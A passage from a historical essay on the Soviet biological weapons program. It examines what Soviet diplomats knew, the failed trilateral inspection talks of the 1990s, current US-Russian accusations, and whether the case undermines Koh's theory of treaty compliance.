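The quiet approach got Western experts into the laboratories, but it didn't end the program. Leitenberg thinks Gorbachev was by then too weak and too dependent on the military and the KGB to confront it. If that is right, an open accusation might not have ended the program either, and it could have driven him from power sooner.

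Keeping the charge private had a drawback, though. A Soviet official who wanted to tell the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar could point to what was already public. Karpov had nothing similar to cite about biological weapons in January 1990, and after May the charge was still known only to the few people the two governments had approached and those who helped draft the replies. The British press didn't print Pasechnik's name until January 1993.

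By 1990 some people in the Soviet Union would also have used the information. On August 22, three weeks after the meeting in Irkutsk, the Moscow weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta printed *Military Secret*, an article by its Urals correspondent, Natalya Zenova (1990). She opened with the death of 6,400 sheep near an American weapons testing center in Utah in 1968, for which the US military had denied responsibility, and demanded an investigation into the deaths in Sverdlovsk. This was close to what Karpov had wanted to tell the West in January. Her readers could not have known that a Soviet institute director had already described the program to the British, or that their foreign minister had just denied it.

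## Who in the Foreign Ministry knew the truth?

In August 1990, Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Eleven weeks earlier, he had received Zaikov's letter about the twelve recipes. Yet Alibek includes even Shevardnadze among the people nobody had officially told about the program.

A diplomat who was not "officially" briefed on the program might have suspected nothing, guessed the truth, or heard part of it from someone. He might also have helped to hide the program, even without inside information, by passing on an answer he didn't believe.

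Five senior officials left enough of a trace between 1988 and 1990 to place them, in some cases only roughly.

| Official | Period | Most likely position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Petrovsky, deputy minister | 1988 to early 1990 | No briefing, may have suspected | His relief at giving up the subject |
| Nikita Smidovich, department head | About 1989 | No briefing, but suspected | He asked the program's managers for the truth |
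| Viktor Karpov, deputy minister | January 1990 | Suspected, or knew part of it | He proposed telling the West more |
| Viktor Karpov | Later in 1990 | Knowingly helped to hide the program | He signed a reply that he called untrue |
| Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy minister | Before May 14, 1990 | Unknown | None |
| Alexander Bessmertnykh | From May 14, 1990 | Knew the Western charge | Two ambassadors told him |
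| Eduard Shevardnadze, minister | 1985 to early 1990 | Probably no full briefing, suspected by the end | Alibek's account and the January draft |
| Eduard Shevardnadze | From May 15, 1990 | Knew part of it | Zaikov's letter |
| Eduard Shevardnadze | August 1, 1990 | Knowingly helped to hide the program | His denial to Baker |

### Smidovich and Petrovsky

At the Inter-Agency Commission, Alibek told Smidovich that the plant at Omutninsk made pesticides. Smidovich grinned. "I'm not stupid," he said. "You can at least tell us the truth." When Alibek insisted that he was telling the truth, Smidovich shook his head and said, "You guys really shouldn't bullshit me." The experts all pretended not to understand what he meant.

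So Smidovich suspected a cover-up, and he felt safe enough to say so in front of a general from the Fifteenth Directorate. He said it half jokingly and may have been trying to get a reaction. In Alibek's account, Smidovich didn't threaten to withhold the reply to the Americans.

Alibek says many of the ministry's senior officials seemed to guess what the experts were hiding. This is only his impression, and he was lying to those officials and probably watching them for signs of disbelief.

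There is less evidence about what Petrovsky knew. At a meeting early in 1990, he said he had an important announcement. Alibek hoped to hear that the threat of American inspections was over, but Petrovsky announced that Karpov would run the next meeting. He was smiling broadly, and when he noticed the others staring at him, he said, "I'm free of all this now. Thank God."

Alibek tells this story just after writing that the strain of so many lies wore some people down, which suggests that Petrovsky knew he was presiding over lies. But Petrovsky had been chairing a meeting about American complaints almost every month, so he might have been glad to stop even if he didn't know.

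### Karpov's signature

Karpov had been in charge of the subject for at most a few months when Alibek brought him the Soviet reply to the British and American démarche. Igor Belousov, the head of the VPK, had orders to prepare the reply, and Biopreparat wrote most of the text. In it, the Soviet Union said that it complied with every clause of the treaty. It admitted that some of its work might look suspicious, but said this was all defensive research.

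Several leaders had to sign the reply before it went to Gorbachev for approval. Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, collected signatures from everyone except Shevardnadze, who refused. Kalinin was extremely anxious, but he later told Alibek, with obvious relief, that it would be enough for Karpov to sign as head of the disarmament department.

Alibek took the paper across Moscow to the ministry. Karpov read it and said he saw a troubled future ahead of Alibek. Alibek answered that he was only the courier and pointed to the names of the men who had already signed. "I know who you are and I know what you do," Karpov said. He added that he also knew that "none of what's written here is true." Alibek said he didn't understand. Karpov told him to forget it, then signed the paper.

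With his remark about who Alibek was, Karpov was telling him that he had seen through his cover story too. Alibek was an army colonel, but he never wore his uniform, and his identity papers described him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat.

It isn't clear how Karpov knew. He may have worked it out from the complaints and the poor answers to them. But the two Central Committee officials who criticized his January draft objected to it as a disclosure. If they meant that literally, someone had given him secret information by the start of 1990, though they may only have meant that he shouldn't have raised the subject.

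Alibek doesn't explain why Karpov signed. Refusing might not have achieved much. Shevardnadze was a minister and a member of the Politburo, and when he refused, the program's managers went to his deputy. They could presumably have found another official if Karpov had refused too.

### How far to trust Alibek

Alibek is the only source for these scenes, and his dates for the démarche and the reply are wrong. He puts the démarche toward the end of 1989 and says the reply was ready for signature by February 1990, but the ambassadors didn't deliver the démarche until May 1990.

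Alibek remembered the whole affair as happening in a different season, not just a different month, since he places Shevardnadze's reaction around the time of Gorbachev's visit to the Vatican "that fall". He may have combined two episodes. Soviet officials were already arguing in January about what to say, so some version of a reply could have existed in February, before there was a démarche to answer. The text that Karpov signed probably dates from the summer, because it offered visits to laboratories, much as Shevardnadze did in Irkutsk.

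Other accounts also misdate the démarche, and Alibek's order of events still makes sense if all of them happened a few months later.

Alibek's claim about missiles is more troubling. *Biohazard* opens with a meeting at army headquarters in late winter 1988, where a general tells Alibek that the leadership has decided to arm the SS-18, a long-range missile, with biological weapons. Alibek also writes that older long-range missiles could carry such weapons by the 1970s. Leitenberg rejects this. He told Congress that no evidence had turned up of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, and that the delivery systems the Soviet military did produce couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

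The planning meeting Alibek describes could have taken place even if nobody ever built the warhead. But he also states the claim about the 1970s as fact, although it was outside his job. He says himself that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its weapons.

That suggests a rough distinction between what he witnessed and what he heard from others. He sat in the commission's meetings and carried the reply to Karpov himself, but his stories about Shevardnadze and Gorbachev mostly came from Kalinin. He reports what Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev said to the two ambassadors, although he doesn't claim to have been there.

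Alibek's account of the diplomats, at least, isn't self-serving. In it, he lies to Smidovich and takes Karpov a briefcase containing what he calls "a portfolio of lies." The Katayev papers also support him on one point, since they show Karpov handling biological weapons as a deputy minister in January 1990, about when Alibek says Petrovsky handed the subject over. Alibek published his book a decade before Hoffman published those papers.

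### When did Shevardnadze find out?

Kalinin told Alibek that Shevardnadze was furious about the démarche and, according to others, had gone straight to Gorbachev to demand an explanation. "Apparently he doesn't like to learn from foreigners" about his own government, Kalinin said. This is secondhand gossip, and Kalinin shared the army's contempt for Shevardnadze.

It fits the documents surprisingly well, though, once the démarche is put in the right order of events. Zaikov addressed his May 15 letter to Shevardnadze as well as Gorbachev. If Shevardnadze had just been to see Gorbachev about the protest, he was an obvious person to include.

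So Alibek and the documents could both be right. Shevardnadze may have gone nearly five years as minister without a briefing, received a partial and misleading one in May 1990, and joined the denial that summer. The eight papers Hoffman published begin in December 1989, so they can't show what he knew in 1986.

Other evidence suggests that Shevardnadze learned of the program earlier. He was already a full member of the Politburo in November 1986, when the program appeared in its papers. Perhaps only some members saw those papers or understood the code name, but it is harder to believe that he noticed nothing.

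On July 27, 1989, three months before Pasechnik defected, Kalinin briefed a Politburo commission on biological weapons. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2011), a set of lecture slides named after Hoffman's book, reproduces figures from the notes Katayev took. Kalinin called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb and said they cost $1 where nuclear weapons cost $800 and conventional weapons $2,000. It would have been obvious to anyone who heard this pitch that Biopreparat's work wasn't purely defensive.

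The slides don't list who attended the meeting. If it was a meeting of the Big Five, on which the Foreign Ministry had a seat, Shevardnadze or someone acting for him may have heard Kalinin speak. An attendance list would help settle what the ministry knew before the defection more than any memoir would.

Shevardnadze's ministry would also hardly have circulated its draft resolution of January 1990 if its leaders had believed the story about bad meat. Shevardnadze probably suspected the truth by then and learned some of the details in May. Alibek found his refusal to sign the reply inexplicable, but Shevardnadze had good reason to refuse if he thought the reply was false.

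The refusal may have made little difference. Alibek also says the formal reply went to the two embassies on Foreign Ministry stationery with Shevardnadze's signature. Perhaps Shevardnadze refused to sign the internal version and then signed the letter, or perhaps Alibek assumed that a minister's letter carried the minister's signature. Either way, Shevardnadze gave Baker the same denial in person.

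Much less is known about Bessmertnykh. His notes show that he heard the Western charge in detail on May 14, but they don't show whether it surprised him. He became foreign minister in January 1991, so from then on the ministry was led by someone who had known about the accusation since the day it arrived.

### The four who supposedly knew everything

Alibek, too, names Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov as the only senior leaders who were fully aware of the program. He doesn't say how he knew this, and Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat managers like him had no clearance for decisions at that level.

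The list includes Kryuchkov, who took over the KGB in 1988, so it can only describe the last years of the program. It also leaves out Belousov, although he headed the VPK, which gave Biopreparat its five-year plan of nearly 300 projects.

Alibek's claim that these four knew everything also cannot be right, because Zaikov's letter misled Gorbachev about the program. Leitenberg says military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. More plausibly, the four were entitled to know everything, but what they heard depended on how honest their subordinates were.

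### Gorbachev before May 1990

Hoffman and Leitenberg seem to disagree about Gorbachev. Hoffman considers his role unclear until May 15, 1990, when Zaikov's letter gave him some details. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew his country had an illegal offensive program.

Leitenberg and Hoffman disagree less than they seem to. Leitenberg is writing about the period when Gorbachev was denying the program to Bush, Thatcher and Baker, and Hoffman agrees with him about that period. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of Hoffman's 2009 talk, he said that Gorbachev by then "certainly knew many of the details". It remains unclear how much Gorbachev knew between 1986 and the spring of 1990.

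The earlier date seems more likely. From 1986, the Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without the agreement of Gorbachev, who led it. Alibek adds that in 1988 Gorbachev signed a decree, drafted by the VPK, for mobile production equipment that could be kept away from inspectors. He also says that Gorbachev responded to Pasechnik's defection by ordering Biopreparat to protect itself from further damage. Neither order is among the eight papers that Hoffman published, and Alibek heard about the second from Kalinin.

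Gorbachev may have believed that he was closing the program down. His closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to do so and never did. That belief would fit the plan to destroy the stockpiles, but not the 1988 decree, if Alibek is right that it called for new production equipment. The military wouldn't have needed such equipment for a program that was about to end.

Gorbachev's answers to Western leaders are weak evidence that he didn't know the truth. On June 8, 1990, about three weeks after Zaikov's letter, he told Thatcher that there were apparently facilities working in this field, "but not quite in this direction." This resembled the closed legend, which Zaikov's misleading letter might have encouraged him to believe. In March 1991, when Baker described a colossal Soviet program, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy, although the Americans and the British had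 been telling him about it for ten months.

Some officials at the Russian Foreign Ministry told Urban around the start of 1993 that Gorbachev had lied. That was easy to say once he was out of power, and it drew attention away from the denials their own ministry had delivered. Pasechnik thought that many high officials must have known. Biopreparat had 25,000 employees by Urban's figure and spent 100 million roubles a year, and Pasechnik didn't believe the Soviet system could support something so large without its leaders knowing its purpose. This is a good argument that the men who approved budgets knew, but a weaker one about diplomats, who had no part in paying for weapons.

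In Alibek's account, Chernyaev answered the ambassadors more carefully than Gorbachev did. Chernyaev said it was possible that the information was wrong, that Gorbachev knew and had not told him, or that neither of them knew, but he did not mention the possibility that both of them knew.

If Gorbachev knew about the program by 1988, he either told Shevardnadze, his foreign minister and one of his closest allies, or let him go on denying it without knowing the facts. None of the eight papers shows which he did.

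### How uninformed were they?

The state kept its diplomats uninformed in the sense that it gave them no briefings or documents about the program. Alibek, who dealt with the diplomats from the program's side, says this clearly, and it fits how the military treated diplomats over legal weapons. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister after the Soviet collapse, called the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union."

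The officials who dealt with American complaints did not all believe what they were sending out. Smidovich didn't believe it by about 1989, and Karpov didn't in 1990. After May 15, 1990, Shevardnadze couldn't claim to be uninformed, although Zaikov had given him a slanted account.

These men still didn't know the details. Karpov could tell Alibek that the reply was false, but he probably couldn't have written a true one. He would have needed to know which institutes made weapons, what they had made and who had ordered it, and the people who could have told him were the ones who had written the false reply.

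These five also weren't typical of the ministry. They were senior men or arms control specialists, and they dealt with the subject while the Americans were complaining constantly. Junior diplomats who read out prepared statements at embassies had far less reason to doubt them. Some may well have suspected nothing, but nobody can show this for any particular person.

The evidence is weakest for the ministry's first ten years of false assurances, from 1975 to 1985. Alibek didn't join the commission until 1988, and the Central Committee papers begin in 1986. The main source for the earlier years is Shevchenko's memoir, which is evidence about Gromyko and Shevchenko himself but not about the ministry's other diplomats.

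## Did the diplomats gain control after Russia admitted the program?

The Russian Foreign Ministry gained a bigger role after 1992 but very little control. Its diplomats could now discuss the program with foreigners, and they led the talks on opening laboratories to visitors. But the Defense Ministry never opened its three main biological institutes.

### The first visits, January 1991

Gorbachev gave way to Western pressure in 1990 and invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) is a participant's account. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, was the only person who took part in all the visits in Russia, the United States and Britain.

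The governments first had to agree on how long each visit would last, how many people would come and what counted as part of a site. These talks took a long time, which let the Soviet authorities clean up and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of parts of the main building, supposedly because of a quarantine. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

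The visitors concluded that Pasechnik had told the truth about these places. They didn't find what Kelly calls a "smoking gun", because almost everything they saw could also have had a peaceful use. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, defected the next year and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons program that Nixon ended. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict equipment for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping its old capability in reserve.

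### Yeltsin's decree and the general

At the end of 1991, the United States gave Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, a CIA memorandum about the program. Like Shevardnadze before him, Kozyrev heard about his own country's weapons from foreigners.

Yeltsin took over in the Kremlin a few weeks later. According to Leitenberg, the United States forced him to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. On April 11, 1992, he issued a decree to end it, and apparently thought that would be enough.

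Yeltsin had already set up a commission in February to oversee disarmament. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who had been resisting the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons, headed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organization, notes in its *Russia Biological Overview* that many of the officers who had run the Soviet program took over this commission and Russia's biological defense work. Oleg Ignatiev, who had handled biological weapons at the VPK since the early 1980s, moved to the commission too.

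General Yevstigneyev of the Fifteenth Directorate and Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, advised Yeltsin to continue the program. Yeltsin promised Western leaders that he would dismiss the officials who had run it, but Leitenberg says he never did. Yeltsin also complained that the military stonewalled his deputies when they tried to find out what was going on. The Foreign Ministry was unlikely to learn more than the president's staff did.

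Russia also had to put its admission in writing. In 1991 BWC members had added a form on past programs, Form F, to their yearly declarations. Russia filled it in for the first time in 1992, but its answers did not satisfy the United States or Britain. By September of that year the Russian government had agreed to clarify them.

The form was part of the problem because it covers only research and development since 1946. Kelly thought this was far too little information to judge how big a program had been or whether it had ended.

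### What the Trilateral Statement promised

In the summer of 1992 another defector reported that illegal work was continuing, some of it at Pasechnik's old institute. The British and American governments protested on August 22, and the three sides met in Moscow on September 10 and 11. Deputy foreign minister Grigory Berdennikov led the Russian delegation, so a diplomat was now formally in charge of the issue.

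In the Trilateral Statement of September 14, 1992, Russia said it had ended offensive research, dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible, and cut its military biological programs' staff by half and their research funding by 30 percent. That left half the staff and most of the research money in place, officially for defense.

| Subject | What the statement promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
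| Civilian sites | Visits at any time | Western experts visited five sites by January 1994 |
| Military sites | A working group to discuss visits, on a reciprocal basis | No visits |
| Past programs | Talks about exchanging confidential accounts | Britain and the United States gave theirs; Russia's fell far short |
| Pasechnik's old institute | A Russian investigation with foreign experts | The investigators found nothing wrong |
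| Joint defense research and converting old weapons plants | Working groups | The three governments did nothing further under the agreement |

The statement was weakest on military sites. It opened civilian sites right away but left visits to military sites to a working group. Leitenberg says Russia committed itself to allowing access to the Defense Ministry's facilities, and the statement did describe visits there with unrestricted access, samples and interviews. But as long as the working group never finished its work, the Defense Ministry could keep foreigners out without openly breaking the agreement.

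### How the talks stalled

The Russian investigation of Pasechnik's old institute took four days in November 1992. Senior academics ran it, but the British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time.

Western experts then visited two pairs of sites, one in the autumn of 1993 and the other in January 1994. (Hansard dates the first pair to September 1993, Kelly to October.) Each round covered only four sites, which led to disputes about where a site ended. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspicious organizations, but the Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site. They would open a neighboring entity only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere.

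Kelly writes that the visitors found signs of illegal work since 1975 at three sites, including Omutninsk, which Alibek had called a pesticide plant. The signs included rooms built to hold lines for filling weapons.

The Russians were also entitled to return visits. In February 1994 they chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, one of which the US government had equipped to make anthrax weapons at the end of the Second World War. Pfizer worried about its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. In March the Russians inspected a company in Liverpool that had packaged vaccine for British soldiers, because they suspected it of making anthrax.

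Kelly thinks reciprocity kept the process going, since the Russians might otherwise have quit. But it drew attention away from Russia and gave Moscow a chance to make its own accusations. The visits also angered the drug industry, and that anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a system of inspections for the BWC.

When the talks turned to military sites, Russian negotiators used a second way to delay. They wanted all three governments to agree on "Rules of the Road" before anyone visited a site. The rules would limit visits to two days, define each site narrowly and require both sides to agree on a visit's purpose in advance. The Russians argued that earlier visits had led to false accusations because there had been no such rules.

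The request wasn't unreasonable in itself. Kelly also thought the 1991 visits had needed clearer procedures, and Britain and the United States had their own military secrets to protect. But each definition gave the governments something else to argue about, and the institutes stayed closed in the meantime. The Russians also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries, and the three governments never settled that issue.

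According to Hansard (1999), the working group met only twice, in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that autumn. In London the British and Americans described their old weapons programs in confidence, and the Russians offered nothing in return. In Moscow the Russians gave a presentation, but it left out much of what their guests had expected. Senior diplomats met once more, in October 1995, but only added another item to the list of disagreements.

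In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Nobody answered the letter, and the talks ended.

### Who overruled the diplomats?

Leitenberg argues that the Foreign Ministry had lost control again. By 1994, he says, the Defense Ministry and the VPK were reversing everything that Russian diplomats agreed to in the talks. If he is right, Western governments were negotiating with diplomats who had no power to keep their promises.

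Kelly neither confirms nor contradicts this. He writes about "the Russian side" as one party and doesn't mention any quarrel between ministries. That may be because he was there as a scientist and inspector, and wouldn't necessarily have seen what happened to an agreement after the diplomats took it home. Leitenberg interviewed former Foreign Ministry officials, who were in a better position to know but also had a reason to blame the military.

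Their accounts differ more on why the talks ended. Leitenberg says Russian negotiators caused the talks to fail and Yeltsin had long since stopped caring, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Kelly thinks none of the three governments had the will to continue. Washington and London had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and they found the visits politically damaging.

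Both accounts can be right. Russian obstruction kept visitors out of the military institutes, and Western fatigue meant that Moscow faced few consequences for it. The unanswered letter fits Kelly's version better, since the Russian Foreign Ministry made the last move.

Leitenberg's claim about the diplomats is also easier to believe because they had so little authority over other weapons. In *Who is in Charge?*, Podvig (2002) studied how Russia negotiated a nuclear treaty that it signed with the United States in Moscow in May 2002. The Foreign Ministry handled the wording and the publicity but had no say over the substance. It wasn't even allowed to deliver concessions, and the defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, presented both of the important ones himself.

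But the generals weren't in charge of that treaty either. Less than two weeks before the summit, a senior officer on the Russian delegation still expected the text to contain limits that it didn't have. President Putin was making the decisions, and Podvig found that Russia no longer had a formal body like the Big Five or Little Five to discuss arms control beforehand. The diplomats had therefore lost even the formal role they once had in those discussions.

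### What the United States says now

The three closed institutes are in Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). By contrast, American and European aid helped to convert the old Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, and Leitenberg says the access that came with the aid gave outsiders confidence that the work there was now legitimate.

American accusations have grown firmer, although no outsider has seen inside the military institutes. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the Bush administration decided in April 2002 not to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC. In its yearly compliance report in April 2021, the State Department stated explicitly for the first time that Russia had an offensive program, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

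The US State Department (2025) repeated the charge in its April report, which found that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and could now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. The report also said that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. The US and Russia held no talks on the subject in 2024.

The public evidence is weaker than the charge that Russia has an active program. The report cites expensive renovation at Sergiyev Posad, which continued in 2024. Satellite images show ten new buildings there since 2021, and at least four of the new laboratories appear to be designed for the most dangerous germs. A country could build such laboratories to develop biological weapons or to defend against them, as Soviet officials knew when they wrote the closed legend. The State Department may also have secret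 evidence.

It also says that Russia has never revealed the existence of any of its military sites in its BWC declarations. That can be accurate only if it excludes the Soviet declarations, because the 1987 declaration named all three towns.

### What Russia says now

According to NTI, Russia's official position is that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them. That denial concerns the present, and the government hasn't clearly taken back Yeltsin's admission about the past. The State Department calls Russia's acknowledgment of the Soviet program "incomplete" and says Russia's yearly declarations have consistently reported nothing new. Individual officers have gone further in denying the past, as Yevstigneyev did with his sabotage theory about Sverdlovsk.

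The Foreign Ministry defends this position in public. On May 12, 2014, five days after Leitenberg told Congress that the military institutes were still closed, the ministry issued a statement accusing American legislators of distorting Russia's position.

The ministry also accuses other countries. For most of the Cold War, Soviet officials falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In March 1992 Primakov, then head of foreign intelligence, admitted that the KGB had invented the story that the Pentagon created AIDS. Senior Russian officers revived such accusations in 1995, while the trilateral talks were failing. In May 2020 the Foreign Ministry issued statements on two consecutive days about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia.

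Russia's accusations now focus mainly on laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defense troops, said that newly declassified American documents supported Moscow's charge of illegal military work there. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), he cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. He also noted that Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had announced an investigation in May into US funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine.

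On October 20 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry official, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that Moscow was still waiting for answers from Washington, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

A list of dangerous germs isn't evidence of weapons. Leitenberg examined Russia's accusations up to 2021 and concluded that they were false and that the Russian government knew it. Most of the laboratories in question had once been connected with the Soviet program, and American money had turned them into public health centers. Russia still has a fair point that Washington should explain what it paid for, especially if American officials withheld information about it. It can also point out that the United States rejected binding inspections in 2001.

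In the Ukrainian case, a general described the evidence and a diplomat then took the accusation to the UN. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether Vorontsov's department can check what the military tells it, or whether its staff are allowed to visit Sergiyev Posad.

The United States is also still sending questions to Moscow. In October 2026 it formally complained about Russia's response to a woman's death that may be linked to a plague laboratory, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). The governor of the Irkutsk region, in Siberia, said health inspectors had found that she died of pneumonia, according to *Russia denies imposing anti-plague measures after death of worker* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Nothing made public so far connects her death with weapons.

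## Does the case refute the theory that officials make states keep their treaties?

Many international lawyers think states keep most of their treaties because officials make a habit of it. Diplomats, legal advisers and compliance staff learn the rules, explain them to colleagues, and object when a ministry wants to break them. The Soviet Union had officials like this, including some who had helped write the BWC, but it still broke the treaty for seventeen years.

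The Soviet case shows that competent treaty officials aren't enough to make a state comply. But it is weaker evidence against the best-known version of the theory, which makes a more careful claim.

### Koh's theory

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, describes a process with three parts in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999). He calls them interaction, interpretation and internalization. First, governments, campaigners and courts deal with one another over a rule. Then a court, conference or agency has to say what the rule means in a particular case. Finally, the rule becomes part of how a country runs itself.

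Internalization can be social, political or legal. The public can come to support a rule so widely that people generally follow it, political leaders can adopt it as policy, or a government can write it into law.

Koh distinguishes complying with a rule from obeying it. A driver who slows from 100 miles an hour to 60 when he sees a police car is complying. If he keeps to the limit on an empty road because he has made the rule his own, he is obeying. Koh thinks law works best when it leads people to obey in this sense, since nobody has to watch them.

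Officials do much of this work inside a government. Koh writes that in-house lawyers, such as those in the State Department's Legal Adviser's Office, acquire "institutional mandates" to keep policy within international law. Agencies also write standard procedures for compliance, as companies do for workplace safety. Koh writes that these habits "act like riverbeds". A government that departs from them runs into friction with other states, and its own agencies may press it to return to them.

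He gives a small example from the US Coast Guard. In 1988 the United States extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve. Four years later it was intercepting Haitian refugees on the high seas and sending them straight home, but refugees who reached American waters were supposed to get a hearing. In November 1992 the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and planned to send the passengers back. Then a Justice Department official learned of a legal opinion on the twelve-mile limit. The Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

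Koh says the process works sporadically and has had spectacular failures. His lecture is about human rights, though he treats that as part of the larger question of why nations obey any international law. He concedes that in arms control, states are still the main players and older theories about power and self-interest largely hold.

### Two other explanations

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes blame most breaches on unclear treaty language or on governments that lack the means to do what they promised. They add that large changes take time. They argue that few governments set out to cheat, so the best remedy is to keep talking and to help those that fall behind.

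Little of this fits the Soviet program. The BWC is unclear about how much defensive work it allows, and the Soviets exploited that in the closed legend. But if Shevchenko is right, the generals planned to keep their weapons before the Soviet Union signed, so they weren't confused about what the treaty meant. The state also had the means to comply, because stopping would have been cheaper than continuing. Incapacity better explains what happened in 1992, when Yeltsin ordered an end to the program but apparently couldn't make his generals open their institutes.

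George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that a good compliance record may only mean that treaties require very little. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would without it. Members have more to gain from breaking a deep treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

The same treaty can require deep changes from one member and almost none from another. In September 1975, James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, testified before the Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies. He said Nixon had decided that the country was safer without biological weapons, whether or not other countries gave them up (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*, 1976). The treaty therefore required almost nothing new of the United States, but it required the Soviet military to give up weapons it wanted, and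 it included no inspections.

This explanation fits the Soviet decision best of the three. But Downs and his colleagues treat a state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out the division between the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry. They can explain why the Soviet Union cheated, but not why its diplomats were poorly placed to object.

### What treaty officials need

Koh's Coast Guard story ended well because the officials knew where the boat was, they asked the lawyers before sending it back, and the Coast Guard changed what it did because of their answer. Koh doesn't present these as general requirements, but his theory needs them. Treaty officials can make a state follow a rule only if they know the relevant facts, other officials consult them before making decisions, and they can stop a breach or report it to someone who will.

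The argument against Koh, which is mostly right, is that Soviet diplomats had none of these things, so they could not have made the state comply.

Nobody briefed the working diplomats on the program. Smidovich had to ask the program's managers for the truth, and they lied to him. If Shevchenko is right, Gromyko did know, but his case doesn't support Koh's theory because he favored signing the treaty anyway. Even an official who knows the facts may care more about how a treaty looks than whether it works.

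The leadership consulted the Foreign Ministry about whether to sign the treaty, but apparently not about expanding the program. In 1990, the program's own managers wrote the replies that the diplomats delivered.

The diplomats were weakest at stopping or reporting a breach. The Defense Ministry could run its institutes without a signature from the Foreign Ministry. For most of this period, a diplomat who suspected a violation had no independent court or legislature to turn to. He could complain to the party leadership, but the leadership had approved the program.

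The failed nuclear deal with Libya is good evidence that these conditions matter. The other agencies needed Gromyko's signature, which gave his ministry a chance to object and, eventually, lasting power over nuclear exports. These officials worked under the same Politburo, and in the same years, as the diplomats who repeated false assurances about biological weapons.

One part of the argument against Koh is unfair, though, because he doesn't rely on officials alone. In his account, campaigners, scientists, judges and legislators also bring a rule into a country from outside, and he gives private campaigners most of the credit for the 1997 treaty banning land mines.

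For most of the BWC's first fifteen years, the Soviet Union had almost none of these people. Soviet scientists did have contact with foreign ones, the sort of network that Koh values and expects to bring rules into a country. But the government used these contacts to spread its false story about bad meat abroad, and several eminent Americans went home more inclined to believe it.

### Was the theory tested?

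Koh's defenders could reply that the Soviet Union never internalized the ban, so its behavior isn't evidence about states that have. They would be right that the ban was missing from Soviet public opinion, policy and law. Pravda didn't print the article that contains the ban, the leadership paid for the weapons, and as late as August 1990 the government was only considering a law against violations.

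But this reply can protect the theory from any evidence. If every breach is taken as proof that the state hadn't internalized the rule, then no breach can count against the claim that states keep the rules they have internalized.

Koh also thinks states reach that point through repeated dealings over a rule, which gradually turn it into a habit. The Soviet case is a fair test of that claim because Soviet diplomats presented the final draft of the BWC, attended its review conferences, submitted yearly declarations, and by 1989 were meeting almost every month to deal with American complaints.

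Soviet officials developed a standing procedure for handling those complaints through the Inter-Agency Commission. The procedure was as regular as any Koh describes, but the commission's job was to protect the program. Repeated contact with other governments made Soviet officials better at answering questions about the treaty but did not make the state more likely to obey it.

One country's conduct over seventeen years can't refute a theory about what states usually do. Koh adopts the lawyer Louis Henkin's view that nearly all nations follow nearly all international law nearly all of the time, which allows for exceptions. But this exception was the largest known biological weapons program, run by one of the treaty's three depositaries. A theory that held for thousands of routine obligations but failed for this one would be of limited use to anyone designing an arms treaty.

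Another defense of Koh is that the ban affected Soviet conduct even though it didn't stop the program. The military had to pay for cover stories and extreme secrecy, and the secrecy made the weapons useless as a deterrent. If the treaty had meant nothing to Soviet leaders, they could have withdrawn from it.

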